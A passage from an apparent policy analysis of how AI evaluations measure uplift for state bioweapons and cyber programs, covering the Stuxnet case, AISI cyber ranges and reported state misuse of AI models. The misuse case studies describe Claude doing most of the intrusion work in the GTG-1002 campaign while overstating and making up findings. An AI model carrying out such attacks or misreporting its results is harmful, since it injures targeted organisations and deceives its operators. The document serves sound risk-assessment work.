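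Repetitions of the study on the stronger open-weight models of 2026 are hard to find, although such tests are now standard advice. The *Singapore Consensus* holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model must analyze the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats these tests as necessary before release, because a developer has to consider the full range of versions that others could make from its model.

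Governments and nonprofits have mostly published work on what the new models can do without custom training or private data. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts after the evaluators gave it initial access to the network, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. Still, a year earlier gpt-oss had failed on all of OpenAI's ranges without hints. Those were different tests, so the two results do not measure the exact gain.

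Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by just a few months on cyber and biology tasks, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. When the best models improve quickly, a model can be only a few months behind them and still trail by a wide margin.

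A state gains more from a better starting model than from the absence of refusals, since OpenAI showed that a capable trainer can remove refusals. OpenAI's 2025 finding about gpt-oss does not carry over to a model that starts from a much higher level of capability.

### What private records add

Scientific papers mostly report what worked. A program's own files also record what failed, under what conditions, and what the staff changed next. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible approaches to a problem and ten of them work. If it tries them in random order, it will need about 91 tries on average to find one. If old records rule out 600 of the failures, it will need about 36. More computing power would let the program consider the 1,000 approaches faster, but could not rule out those 600 unless a model can predict the failures from public knowledge.

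Records of failed attempts also help a program check a model's suggestions. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts with five good results, a check that wrongly passed 1% of the bad results let about ten through. If a program uses its records to train a check that wrongly passes only 0.1%, about one bad result gets through and most of what passes is good. A model trained only on successes has little data for learning to tell good results from bad ones.

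Some evidence suggests that a lack of unpublished detail limits what models can do. In OpenAI's first experiments, the model trailed human experts most at debugging laboratory protocols. The researchers had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet to create training data for this skill, but the model still fell short of the experts. Artificial mistakes in public protocols may be a poor substitute for records of what goes wrong in the lab. The *Singapore Consensus* also cites a 2025 finding that removing text about biological hazards from a model's early training data made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning dangerous abilities later as other methods did. If missing data holds a model back that much, private data that fills the gap is valuable to the actor who owns it.

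Another result in the OpenAI study points the other way. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's early training but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. When the researchers trained both models in the same way to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. They suggested that adversaries may not get quick wins by adding biology data back. But this result only concerns adding more of the same public material, and halving a dataset leaves many copies of the common facts in place. Neither result tests what happens when a model learns from a weapons program's secret records, which no public study could do.

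Private data can be hard to use for training. Old records may be incomplete, inconsistent or on paper, and a small program may have too few of them. Secrecy can also prevent engineers in one department from using another's records. The argument from private data is strongest for a program that has kept good records for decades, and weak for a new one.

### General progress against specialized tuning

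Many people in AI expect general models to overtake specialized ones, and the OpenAI study supports that view. Without special training for the cyber tests, o3 still beat a gpt-oss model that had it. Gpt-oss was held back by a lack of persistence and poor tool use, which a better general model would fix without any secret data.

A simple calculation helps to show when tuning is still worthwhile. Let t be the points that tuning adds to a model's score, g the points that the best general models gain each month, and d the number of months by which the tuned model's starting point trails the newest general model. The tuned model's advantage is then

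t − g × d.

If tuning adds ten points and general models gain one point a month, a tuned model built on a six-month-old base is four points ahead of the newest untuned model, but one built on a twelve-month-old base is two points behind it. At this hypothetical pace, the largest gain from OpenAI's additional cyber methods, four points, would disappear after four months. Under these assumptions, a government would do better to obtain the newest model than to spend a year improving an old one.

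But a state can keep its data and tune each new model on it, because the records do not go out of date as tuned weights do. Whether t shrinks as general models improve then depends on what the records contain. It will shrink if they mostly teach skills that a better model picks up from public sources, as the cyber results suggest. It may hold steady or even grow if they contain unpublished facts that a model could not work out from public ones. Laboratory work seems more likely than software to depend on such facts, because a model can often run a program to find out what it does.

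The two cases therefore need different tests. A developer worried about general progress can learn a lot by testing its newest model hard. To measure the effect of private data, it would need that data or something similar. A test without either provides little information about t for a program that has the data.

### Government versions of commercial models

Governments already adapt commercial models to secret work, the United States most openly. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes models built for agencies that work in classified environments. The models refuse less when handling classified material, understand intelligence and defense documents better, and are better at relevant languages and at interpreting cybersecurity data for analysts. Anthropic says they went through the same safety testing as its other models. Its description covers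 analysis, planning and operational support, and does not indicate that the models were trained on weapons records.

Anthropic announced in July 2025 that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, would give more than 10,000 scientists and other staff access to advanced AI, including Claude, for work that included research on nuclear deterrence. That month, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

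By early 2026 these arrangements covered refusals as well. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Biddle obtained a contract document asking for "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. OpenAI says it rejected that language and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, so it remains unsettled whether the final contract included the language. The document is at least good evidence of what the department wanted.

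In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarized a report by MIT Technology Review. Models could already read classified data but were not trained on it. The training would take place in accredited data centers, the Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would rarely see it. The Pentagon intended to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images. If the plan goes ahead, a developer's public tests will cover a different model from the one the military uses.

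Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much control a supplier keeps under a contract. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses and then designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld one such designation at the end of September 2026, and Anthropic has challenged the ruling. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A state that trains its own model, or downloads one, does not depend on a supplier in this way.

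The Pentagon's response also supports the case for general progress. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology official, said that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a customer that can change models within months probably does not depend heavily on tuning that only one supplier can do.

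Governments can also be slow to use what they buy. Another US official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, because the military's GenAI.mil platform did not allow them to build AI agents or connect the model to email. In the calculation above, such a delay makes d large and can cancel the benefit of private data. However, GenAI.mil is an unclassified platform for general use, so it is weak evidence about the most capable programs. An insider told the Hindustan Times that the National Security Agency, America's signals-intelligence service, was a pocket of excellence, while many other agencies were building their own software around commercial chatbots and often ending up far behind the public versions.

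## Expert staff, laboratories and practical skill

A program with a good model and decades of private records still needs people who can do what the records describe. Much of that ability is tacit knowledge, or skill learned by doing. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the George Mason University biodefense scholar gives an example from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality so high that Western scientists suspected they were made up. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed that his group used oil from human skin instead of animal grease. The British scientists then needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

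Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2012 article expanded into a book in 2014, that a bioweapons program's success depends largely on how it organizes and manages people. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the book, explain that she distinguishes skills people could put into words, if someone noticed them, from skills nobody can fully explain. A language model can learn which grease to use once someone has written it down, but it has much less information about the feel of a delicate procedure, which may take a year to learn even with written instructions.

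### Years to build a skill, and years to move it

Much of Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Vector, a Soviet laboratory founded in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists from the local university. According to her, they still spent about five years learning weapons work, with training from an established Soviet facility. The American scientists started with no one to learn from, and told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough about the agents they worked on. She also cites interviews in which American nuclear scientists estimated that turning a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist takes five to ten years.

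Moving a skill between sites can take years. One Soviet institute received a sample and about 400 pages of documents from the institute that had developed a weapon, but failed to produce the weapon for two years. The developers then came to help, and it still took three more years to succeed. The final product differed from the original because the staff had to adapt the process to the new site. A language model might have helped the staff read the documents and find gaps, but they struggled even with help from the people who wrote the documents.

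A civilian virologist on a test panel knows roughly as much about weapons work as Vector's recruits did on their first day. The panel can judge how much a model helps a skilled civilian, but its members are unlikely to know what would help someone with five years of weapons experience. Few Americans have such experience because the United States ended its bioweapons program in 1969.

Even people with practical skill can misjudge the work at first. When Ouagrham-Gormley asked former weapons scientists whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon, they said it would be easy. She then asked them to describe each stage, and they concluded that it was much harder than they had thought. A test team that asks experts for an overall impression of a model may get a similarly hasty answer.

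Secrecy makes it harder to share skills. A covert program splits its staff into groups that know little about each other's work, so a scientist who is stuck may not know that a colleague has solved the same problem. Managers also pick people they trust, who may not be the best at the job. In South Africa's program, a dentist ran one of the facilities.

### What the Soviet Union, Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo achieved

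Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that included Vector, ran much of the Soviet program after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet program had more money, experts and facilities than the American one. Lynn Eden, who introduces the roundtable, cites a newspaper report on a defector that put Soviet production of anthrax bacteria in the hundreds of tons. But officials imposed rigid plans, the facilities were far apart, scientists sometimes falsified results, and the program fell short of what its leaders wanted.

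The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, asks how the Soviets achieved anything if their organization was as bad as Ouagrham-Gormley claims. He suggests that the program's size and fragmentation may have helped by protecting scientists from Moscow's interference. He also complains that she never defines success. In 1979, years before the program had what she counts as a finished weapon, an accidental leak from a Soviet facility might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown toward the city. A program that fails by military standards can therefore still be extremely dangerous.

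Iraq began with a reasonably strong scientific base, but according to Hymans the government soon replaced professional scientists with loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Some of the remaining experts had trained in the wrong fields, such as cancer research. Ouagrham-Gormley counts the biological weapons program as a failure. However, Iraq told United Nations inspectors in 1995 that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the 1991 Gulf War, so whether the program failed also depends on the definition of success.

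Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money but no government behind it. The people in charge of its biological work had little relevant expertise, and when the cult moved the work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, they lost some of the skill they had built up. They never produced a usable biological weapon. The cult's chemical program got further. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and severely injured 50, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*.

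State programs differ so much that the same test result can mean different things for each. A model that explains standard laboratory methods would have added little at Biopreparat, which had people to teach those methods. It might have helped Iraq more by replacing some of the expertise that the government had driven out. It would have done little about falsified results or frightened staff in either program.

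### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI can supply practical skill comes from an experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

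Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One task was measuring small volumes of liquid, and the three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified virus. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and graders did not know which group had produced the samples. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

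| Outcome | With models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, participants who stayed for nearly the whole study | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would finish. They calculated afterwards that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

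The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, so the data are consistent with a moderate loss, no effect, or a gain of more than double. For the three core tasks alone, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

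Participants with models did make more progress along the way. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. That group also grew cells successfully about six days earlier. The models seem to have helped people get started, but this mattered less by the end of the harder tasks.

The trial can rule out a very large effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends designing uplift trials around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and uses a fivefold gain as an example. The trial's interval has an upper end of 2.62, which leaves little room for a fivefold gain among novices using mid-2025 models but is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

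The results also count against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells in eight weeks without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so video may convey some of the skill that text cannot.

### Why a novice result does not transfer to a state team

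The estimated 1.42-fold gain cannot apply to any group with a baseline success rate above about 70%, because the group's rate would then exceed 100%. A state's trained technicians would start close to 100% on most of these tasks. Any uplift for them would have to appear as faster work, fewer staff, or success at harder tasks that the trial did not include.

Novices also use models differently from experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. On the DNA task, models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. The group with models requested its first materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. An experienced molecular biologist would probably have caught many of the errors.

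The conditions were also unlike those of a state program. Participants had no colleagues to learn from and at most 156 hours, or about four working weeks. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a new program would have to acquire, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous process. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research organization Epoch AI, expect such trials to overstate uplift when the task is too simple or the infrastructure is already provided. Short trials can also understate it, because real attackers may have more time and motivation. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out for a novice, and other errors may matter more for a state team.

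### Whether experts gain more or less

Trials of experienced scientists working in a laboratory with and without AI would address the question directly, but they are hard to find, as are trials of established teams. Before the Hong trial, hands-on studies of any kind were rare, and most were very small or short.

Comparisons that include experts mostly use written work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists four early studies, the largest of which was OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift, though average accuracy scores rose by 0.88 points out of ten for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students. Anthropic has since compared PhD-level biologists with and without its models, also on written plans. These studies can show whether a model helps an expert write a better plan, but not whether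 it helps a laboratory carry out the plan sooner.

Experts may gain little from AI because they already have the information. Peppin and colleagues argue that information is only an early step toward a biological attack, and that training, equipment and materials remain major barriers. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. A state weapons program would employ people from that group, so it is likely to gain less from general explanations than a novice would. Several of the researchers work for AI developers, including Cohere, and their conclusion that AI posed no immediate risk is based on models from 2024 or earlier.

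Experts may gain more from AI models than novices do because they can use help that is only partly right, asking precise questions and discarding bad suggestions. According to Transformer, red-teaming by Google and Anthropic generally found that models speed up experts' research but confuse novices, partly by being too agreeable and leaving out details. Most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. These views are informed opinion rather than measurement, and one of the examples was a disgruntled virologist rather than a government.

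Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure uplift. In an invented procedure with ten steps that must all go right, a novice who gets each step right half the time will finish about 0.1% of the time. If the novice follows a model that is right 70% of the time on each step, and can't spot its mistakes, that rises to about 2.8%. An expert who gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 60% of the time. If the expert starts from the model's suggestions and corrects nine in ten of its errors, each step goes right 97% of the time and the expert finishes about 74% of the time.

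The novice's chance of success has grown about 29-fold, a gain of fewer than three percentage points, while the expert's has grown by less than a quarter, a gain of 14 points. The novice's gain matters more if the concern is how many people could succeed by luck, and the expert's matters more if the concern is the actor most likely to succeed. An expert gains nothing if the corrections take longer than doing the work without the model.

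Researchers also disagree about how much expert knowledge models can capture. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, according to Transformer. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test at SecureBio, suggests that people may call some knowledge tacit only because no one can hold all the scattered pieces in their head. If he is right, even a state's best specialists could learn from a model. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a machine could fully capture tacit skill and thinks a human will always have to be involved. She gave the interview before o3 was released, and the test result is a good reason to doubt the broad version of her claim. But answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out, and Ho and Berg note that multiple-choice tests generally miss physical skill learned through practice.

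### Faster design in a ten-year program

Even a large gain for experts may do little for a program if it affects only a short stage. Suppose that a weapons program takes ten years, of which two go to design, and that AI makes design five times faster. Design then takes 0.4 years, the other work still takes eight, and the program takes 8.4 years. If AI made design instant, the program would still take eight. In general, if a stage takes up a fraction f of a program lasting T years, and AI makes that stage s times faster, the new length is

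T × [(1 − f) + f/s].

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A test of design alone would record a fivefold uplift, but the program would finish only 16% sooner. Ho and Berg quote a similar argument from a 2025 paper by Norwood, who accepts that AI could help with design but sees the move to repeated real-world testing as a significant bottleneck.

The Soviet nuclear program is a rough parallel. It received information about the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and set its own design aside to save time. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, Soviet scientists then had to repeat the calculations and laboratory work to verify the information, so they did not save the time they had hoped to. Scientists who receive a design from an AI model would have at least as much reason to check it.

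The result changes if AI speeds up other stages. The table divides the remaining eight years into three for staff to learn the work and five for building and testing. The split is invented, but a learning period of several years fits the experience at Vector.

| What AI speeds up | Design | Learning | Building and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
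| Design, five times faster | 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 8.4 |
| Design, instant | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Design five times faster, learning twice as fast | 0.4 | 1.5 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Design five times faster, building and testing twice as fast | 0.4 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| All three stages at these speeds | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Halving the time for building and testing saves more time than making design instant. Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments on instruction, could help do this. Transformer reports that they are starting to reduce the need for hands-on skill, but that many bioengineering tasks are still too complex to automate fully. Better designs could also shorten building and testing without robots, if fewer designs failed and the program needed fewer rounds of testing.

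The formula also assumes that the program would eventually finish without AI. If nobody in a program can do an essential step, it may never finish, and a model that supplies the missing skill could let it finish in, say, ten years. The uplift ratio is then infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. An essential skill is more likely to be missing in a program that has lost its experts, as Iraq's did, than in one with a full staff.

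The time saved can also be less than the formula predicts. If some staff learn and build while others are still designing, the program's length depends on whichever work takes longest, and faster design may save no time. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools also bring new problems, and that users without enough experience can't tell whether a failure comes from the tool or from their own mistake.

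A state might also save on staff, not just time. If a model allowed 30 people to do the work of 100, the program might still take ten years, but it would have fewer people to vet and less need to divide them into groups that cannot talk to each other. By Ouagrham-Gormley's own argument about secrecy, a smaller staff should share its skills better. The program would probably also be harder for other governments to detect.

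## Intelligence support and access to real targets

A weapons program can develop skill in its own laboratories, but a cyber operation has to work on someone else's network. Intelligence services help operators learn about that network and get into it. Intercepted messages, stolen documents or earlier intrusions can reveal what equipment the target runs and who maintains it. The services can also recruit human sources, who may describe a system or carry something into a building with no internet connection. Some services keep a stock of software flaws that manufacturers don't know about, along with servers and front companies that hide who is behind an operation. With enough information, a service can build a copy of the target and rehearse on it.

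A test team usually attacks a network built for the test, and the model has only the information it finds during the test. Tests that a government runs on its own classified systems come closer to a state operation, because the government knows those systems as well as an intruder with excellent sources would.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, is the best-documented operation that drew on all of these resources. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed it in a program code-named Olympic Games, which began in 2006. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation, and Sanger relied on unnamed officials, so how the operation was organized is less certain than how the software worked.

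According to Sanger, the operation began with reconnaissance software that mapped the plant's control systems and sent the results back. The United States then built copies of the equipment, using centrifuges of the type Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear program, and tested the attack on them in its national laboratories. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the operation relied on engineers and maintenance workers with access to the site, some of them spies and others unaware of what they were carrying.

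The security company Symantec analyzed the Stuxnet code and found that it exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows. Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers, not counting managers and testers, had worked on it for about six months. By that estimate, a model that wrote all the code instantly would have saved about half a year in an operation that ran for about four years before its discovery. The model could have saved more time by helping engineers interpret the reconnaissance or plan the rehearsals, but a test of programming skill would not measure that help.

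Even with this support, Stuxnet's effect was temporary. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months. Stuxnet is also an extreme case, because the attackers wanted to break particular machines on an isolated network. Most espionage needs less support, although groups such as Volt Typhoon still study each organization at length before they break in.

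### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is an AISI test of whether a model can carry out a whole attack rather than one isolated task. It has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it and then take it over.

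| Reported in 2026 | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished, with an average of 16 steps |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025 |
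| July | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Ten attempts give a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as three versus six successes would appear about 37% of the time. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave GPT-5.5's first result as 2 of 10, and AISI later gave 3 of 10, a difference too small to matter. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

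AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is closer to Stuxnet because it includes industrial control equipment. The early version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial part, so AISI could not judge the model's ability there. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This is an advance, but it does not show that a model could work out how to damage a particular plant whose design is secret.

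The ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Their designers built in the weaknesses, so there is always at least one way through. A real network may have no such route, or none that anyone can find in time. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone has gained access to them.

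Undefended ranges are also becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) ran exercises with and without defenders, and an AI attacker took over both simulated networks in the undefended exercises. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing against active defenders.

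### Why the error can run both ways

Real networks have defenses that The Last Ones range lacks, so a model's score on it can serve as an upper limit for an attacker who starts with as little knowledge as the model does. A state could exceed that limit because it may already have a map of the network, a working password, a source on the staff or a foothold from an earlier operation, and each of these can remove steps from the attack.

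A simple calculation shows how the two effects can offset each other. Suppose a model completes all 32 steps with probability r, and that the steps are equally hard and independent of one another. If intelligence shortens the attack to m steps, and defenders have a probability d of catching and expelling the attacker at each step, the chance of success is

r^(m/32) × (1 − d)^m.

The table uses the newer Mythos Preview's 60% for r and an invented 5% for d.

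| Steps left for the model | No defenders | Defenders with a 5% chance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (no inside information) | 60% | 12% |
| 16 | 77% | 34% |
| 8 | 88% | 58% |

The range score is about five times an uninformed attacker's chance of success against the defended network. It is almost exactly right for a state whose information lets it skip three-quarters of the steps, but it would understate that state's chances against a target as poorly defended as the range.

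Some steps are harder than others. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. One piece of information that got a model past a step like that could help more than information that removed ten easy ones. AISI cannot tell from these results whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. A state could bring in a specialist for the first problem and find a shorter route for the second.

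RAND saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. That advantage was small and accidental, but a state cyber agency can gain a larger one deliberately by returning to networks it has entered before.

The Last Ones gives the model its initial access, an advantage that matters most for attackers without intelligence support. If an attacker gets into only one target in six, the 12% in the table falls to about 2% per target, but it does not fall for a state that already has access.

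### GTG-1002

Evidence from real operations is scarce. The most detailed early account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude to target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, mapped the operation over ten days and banned the accounts as it found them.

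Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved important decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it and which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The model also sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, an ability that a cyber range does not measure if the exercise ends when the attacker takes over the network.

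If human effort were the group's only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations by doing only 10% to 20% of the work themselves. The actual gain was probably smaller. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The operators had to check every result, and the group apparently failed to breach most of its targets.

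The share of the work that Claude did is also different from uplift. To estimate uplift, Anthropic would have to know what the group could have done over the same period with its own staff and ordinary software. The group relied mainly on publicly available security tools and put its own engineering into connecting them to the model, so it may have been able to do much of this without Claude, only more slowly. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations, so the company may have seen only the early part of a larger effort. It also could not see what other intelligence the group used to pick its targets.

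Outside specialists doubted parts of the account. Security companies usually publish technical traces of an intrusion, such as network addresses and file signatures, so that others can look for the same attackers. Anthropic's report contains none, and critics objected that they could not check its claims. The report also gives no evidence for attributing the group to China. The 80% to 90% figure is based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and Anthropic does not define the unit of work. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and its monitoring works, although it also admitted that hackers had misused its product.

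These doubts weaken the attribution and the exact percentage more than the basic finding that someone used a model to run intrusions with little supervision. Anthropic has since described similar operations in more detail. In its September 2026 report, it calls the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored," which is more cautious than its original description.

### What companies reported in 2026

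The company reports from 2026 describe states using models widely, at first mostly to save time. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia that used Google's Gemini to research targets, write convincing messages and fix code. One Chinese group consulted the model several days a week. Google had not yet seen any state group gain an ability that fundamentally changed the threat.

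By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a more systematic use of AI to look for software flaws. It reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Google judged that the resulting collection of attacks would be impractical to manage without AI. Other actors experimented with giving a model a public library of more than 85,000 past flaws collected by a Chinese reporting platform. The same method would work just as well with a cyber agency's private records.

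OpenAI's public cases from 2026 mostly concern propaganda and the harassment of critics. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes a February report in which the company said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, among others. The report also covered a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* notes that the groups used AI as one part of larger operations. In June, OpenAI described accounts that probably belonged to staff at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments (*June 2026 Threat Report*). Such contractors make it harder to define a state program, but these cases are weak evidence about whether models help states break into networks.

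The most detailed cases are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. One actor, GTG-20006, matched public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in drone technology. AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's software and rebuilt it if so. Human operators mostly stepped in to improve the automated process.

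GTG-20006 also shows how a real operation can reach a target indirectly. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest internet for hotels, then used guests' details to single out people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. A simulated company network does not include hotels where officials might stay. Microsoft had published its own account of the hotel operation in July, so this case has some of the outside support that GTG-1002 lacked.

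A second group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates. Their automated research found more than a dozen possible new flaws in commercial products in one month, and they tested attacks on laboratory copies of the products. Anthropic calls this espionage and says some of the material the group collected matched state priorities, but does not identify a government agency behind it. The case suggests that small teams can now afford test copies of commercial products. Copying a secret facility such as Natanz is still much harder.

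Anthropic concludes from its cases that state and non-state actors now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. Its best evidence is the case of a French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen access to AI services and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. That is a higher success rate than GTG-1002 seems to have achieved, though against different targets. The cases suggest that AI can replace much of the labor that only large teams used to supply. They provide little evidence about operations that depend on human sources or years of hidden access, and Anthropic notes that none of the attacks in the report needed an entirely new technique. Its claim is therefore more convincing for the kind of attack its monitoring found than for something like Stuxnet.

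### What the companies cannot see

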